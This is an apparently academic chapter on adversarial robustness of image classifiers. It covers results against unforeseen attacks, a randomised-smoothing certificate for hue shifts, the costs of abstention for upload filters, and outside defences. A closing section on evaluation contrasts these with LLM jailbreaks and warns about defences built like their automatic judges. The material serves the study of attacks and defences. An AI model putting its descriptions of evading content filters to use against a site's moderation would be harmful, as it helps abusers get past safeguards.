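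The scores below come from a 2023 revision of the paper. The last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies, which is an upper bound on a classifier's accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the attacks.

| Classifier | No attack | Pixel noise up to 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
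| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_2$ noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2, large version | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Norm-ball training helps, as the three ResNet-50 rows show, but a strong modern network can do as well without it. ConvNeXt-V2 got every picture wrong under pixel noise but still beat both norm-ball-trained ResNet-50s on the unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, the general-purpose network used earlier for copy matching, scored highest.

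Too much norm-ball training can make a network less robust to unforeseen attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a relative score, on which 100 means doing as well as the best network trained on that attack. When they raised the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against $\ell_\infty$ noise rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training on $\ell_2$ noise gave an average of 50.7, and adding $\ell_\infty$ noise doubled the computation but raised the average only to 50.9. AugMix, a method that needs little computation, mixes random edits into the training pictures without searching for harmful ones. It raised the average for an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

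Newer results don't suggest the gap has closed. In the SCOOTER study of 2025, the attack that uses colour palettes from real scenes fooled a hardened ResNet-50 on 92.2% of images, although ResNet-50 is far from the strongest network. Researchers still harden classifiers against changes within a norm ball. All four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues selected in 2026 to make their test pictures, including two large transformer networks, had been trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255.

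### What a certificate for colour shifts proves

A test covers only the settings tried. Engstrom and colleagues checked 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each picture, which proves nothing about the angles in between. A certificate is a proof that covers every setting in a range.

The hue shift from earlier is a convenient case because two shifts in a row simply add up. Shifting every hue by 0.1 and then by 0.2 gives the same picture as one shift of 0.3, apart from rounding. This lets a defender use randomised smoothing, a technique first developed for pixel noise. The proof goes as follows:

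1. The defender draws many random hue shifts $s$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, recolours the picture with each one, classifies all the results and returns the most common label.
2. Suppose a share $p$ of these recoloured pictures, more than half, get the label "truck".
3. An attacker shifts the hue by $a$ before submitting the picture. Because shifts add, the classifier now sees total shifts of $a + s$, which follow the same bell curve moved sideways by $a$.
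4. The share of "truck" answers falls the most if the classifier says "truck" for every shift on one side of a cut-off and never on the other, and the attacker moves the curve across that cut-off. Even then, the share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|a|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

5. This share stays above one half, and the answer stays "truck", whenever

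$$|a| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.977$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2, so the certificate covers every hue shift of less than 0.2 in either direction. For a red truck, that range runs from yellowish green through red to purple. The program estimates $p$ from a limited number of draws, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

Rotations are harder to certify. Rotating a digital image requires interpolating between pixel values, so a rotation of 10 degrees followed by one of 20 doesn't exactly match a single rotation of 30. The corners also leave the frame. The proof therefore needs an extra step that bounds the effect of these discrepancies.

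The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may be wrong. If most of the recoloured trucks get the label "car", it guarantees the wrong label. Where colour helps define the object, as with the goldfinch, keeping the same answer after a colour change may be a mistake.

Many content-preserving changes also fall outside the proof, such as a hue shift of 0.3 or a recolouring that changes the truck and the sky differently. A content-constrained attacker can submit a different picture, which the certificate for this truck image does not cover.

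Poursaeed and colleagues measured the effect of this gap on a smoothed classifier with a certificate against $\ell_2$ pixel noise. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on unattacked images to 37.8% when they adjusted StyleGAN's noise values and 21.7% when they adjusted its style values.

### Declining to answer

If a classifier is allowed to decline when unsure, an attacker who needs a wrong label has to make it confidently wrong. Whether this helps depends on what happens after the classifier declines.

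A driver's aid that reads speed-limit signs and shows the limit on the dashboard can leave the display blank when it is unsure. This does little harm because the driver is already watching the road and can read the sign. A car without a driver would need some other safe response.

When an upload filter can't classify a picture, it can publish it, block it or send it to a reviewer. If it publishes the picture, an attacker only has to make the filter unsure, which is easier than making it confidently wrong. If it blocks the picture, innocent users lose their photographs, and a malicious user can cause this on purpose by altering harmless images. If it uses reviewers, a site with a million uploads a day that declines to classify 2% of them would have 20,000 pictures to review, which would take about 167 hours of work every day at half a minute each. Declining on 20%, as the bird-or-bicycle contest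 allows for ordinary pictures, would mean 200,000 reviews a day. An attacker could also lengthen the queue by uploading thousands of confusing images.

Recognising which pictures to decline is also harder than it sounds, as the title of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) suggests. Suppose a defence labels every unaltered test image correctly and, for any picture within a distance $\epsilon$ of one, either gives the right label or declines. We can turn it into a classifier that correctly labels every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of a test image, without declining any. Given a picture $x'$, the new classifier searches all the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the defence accepts, and returns the defence's label for that picture. If $x'$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of a test image $x$, the search succeeds because the defence accepts $x$. Any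 picture it finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label is right.

The search could take impossibly long, so this isn't a practical classifier. But a good detector at one distance still implies a robust classifier, at least in principle, at half that distance. If someone claims to detect attacks far beyond the range at which any known classifier is robust, their test was probably weak.

### Measures outside the classifier

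Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender may not have to secure the classifier. For example, the iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map as well as an ordinary picture, so a thief can't unlock the phone with a flat photograph. The owner of an image filter has other options, which affect different attackers.

| Measure | Effect on the action space | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
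| Query limits | leave it unchanged, but allow fewer tries from the content-constrained or unconstrained set | somebody with a copy of the classifier |
| Account penalties | leave it unchanged, but make each failed try expensive | somebody with many cheap accounts |
| User reports | narrow the content-preserving and content-constrained sets to pictures that viewers tolerate or don't understand | a pirate whose viewers want to see the match |
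| Human review of uploads | narrows the same two sets to pictures whose payload a reviewer misses | somebody who hides a slogan in a harmless scene |
| A guard beside a camera | narrows the unconstrained set to non-suspicious inputs | somebody with a convincing disguise |

Human review is the strongest of these for an upload filter, because a reviewer can usually see what other viewers would see in the picture. It works less well when the offence depends on facts outside the picture. For example, a reviewer may recognise an intimate photograph without knowing that the woman in it did not agree to its publication.

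User reports come too late to stop the first viewers from seeing a picture, but they give the defender examples to train on. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that reports may also make a weak classifier good enough to use, since people can correct its errors. Responding to a single observed attack can be useful too. Spammers often misspelled suspicious words on purpose, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed a filter that coped with the misspellings, though it didn't stop every possible spam message.

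Whether a classifier should behave randomly also depends on how many tries an attacker is allowed. Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda* calls for models that keep changing their decisions, so that attackers can't reuse a mistake. But *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and recommends avoiding it where possible.

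Randomness in a classifier helps against a content-constrained attacker but hurts against a content-preserving one, unless the site also stops people from resubmitting the same picture. Suppose a fixed classifier is always wrong on the same 10% of pictures, while a random one is wrong on 10% of tries for every picture. A harasser with one particular photograph has a 10% chance of getting it past the fixed classifier, however often they resubmit it, but an 88% chance of getting it past the random one within 20 tries. A spammer who can draw new pictures will soon find one that gets past either classifier. The fixed classifier will then accept that picture every time, and the random one only 10% of the time.

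### Can anyone evaluate an open-ended defence?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that research on such broad problems is making measurable progress. They write mainly about language models and use the norm ball for image classifiers as a contrast. With a norm ball, a number limits how much the attacker can change the image, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label, and gradients find strong attacks. In a "jailbreak", where somebody tries to get harmful text out of a chatbot, any prompt is allowed and people disagree about what counts as harmful. The best attacks often come from human experts rather than automatic search, so a defender can't easily find the worst case.

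They attribute much of this to whether the attacker's goal depends on the input. Turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog isn't an interesting attack, so image researchers limited how far the altered picture could be from the original. Harmful text is unwanted whatever the prompt, so there is no original to measure distance from. Spam filter designers face much the same problem, because an advertisement is unwanted whatever picture the spammer started from.

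Image classifiers are still easier to evaluate because attackers can follow gradients through pixels or a generator's settings, and because wrong labels are easy to count once people have agreed on what a picture shows. But automatic judging causes similar problems in both fields. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence built like the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective, because it may fail on the same inputs as the judge. An image filter that shares a network with the program checking the content would have the same advantage.

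Some researchers see the move to open-ended problems as progress, since real attackers were never limited to a norm ball. Rando and colleagues respond that demonstrating an attack on a real system is worthwhile even if nobody can score it precisely, as long as the harm is clear. But they say research meant to improve understanding should use small, well-defined problems, so that people can compare methods and build on earlier results. They argue that if the field can't solve those problems, it has little hope of solving broader ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise treats worst-case testing as a measure of progress in machine learning, separate from its use in security.

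Solving one bounded problem may not help with the next, which is the difficulty with this argument for them. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best norm-ball defences train directly on the measure used to test them and don't seem to generalise. Kang and colleagues' finding that scores fall at larger budgets supports this. But bounded problems aren't limited to norm balls. Hue shifts, rotations and adversarial snow also have formulas, and they are closer to what a pirate or a harasser might do.

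A bounded test can also refute a claim of general robustness. A classifier that withstands every content-preserving change must withstand each family of such changes, so failing on one family is enough, as DINOv2 does with 14.2% accuracy under the snow attack. Even a perfect score on all eight attacks wouldn't establish the claim.
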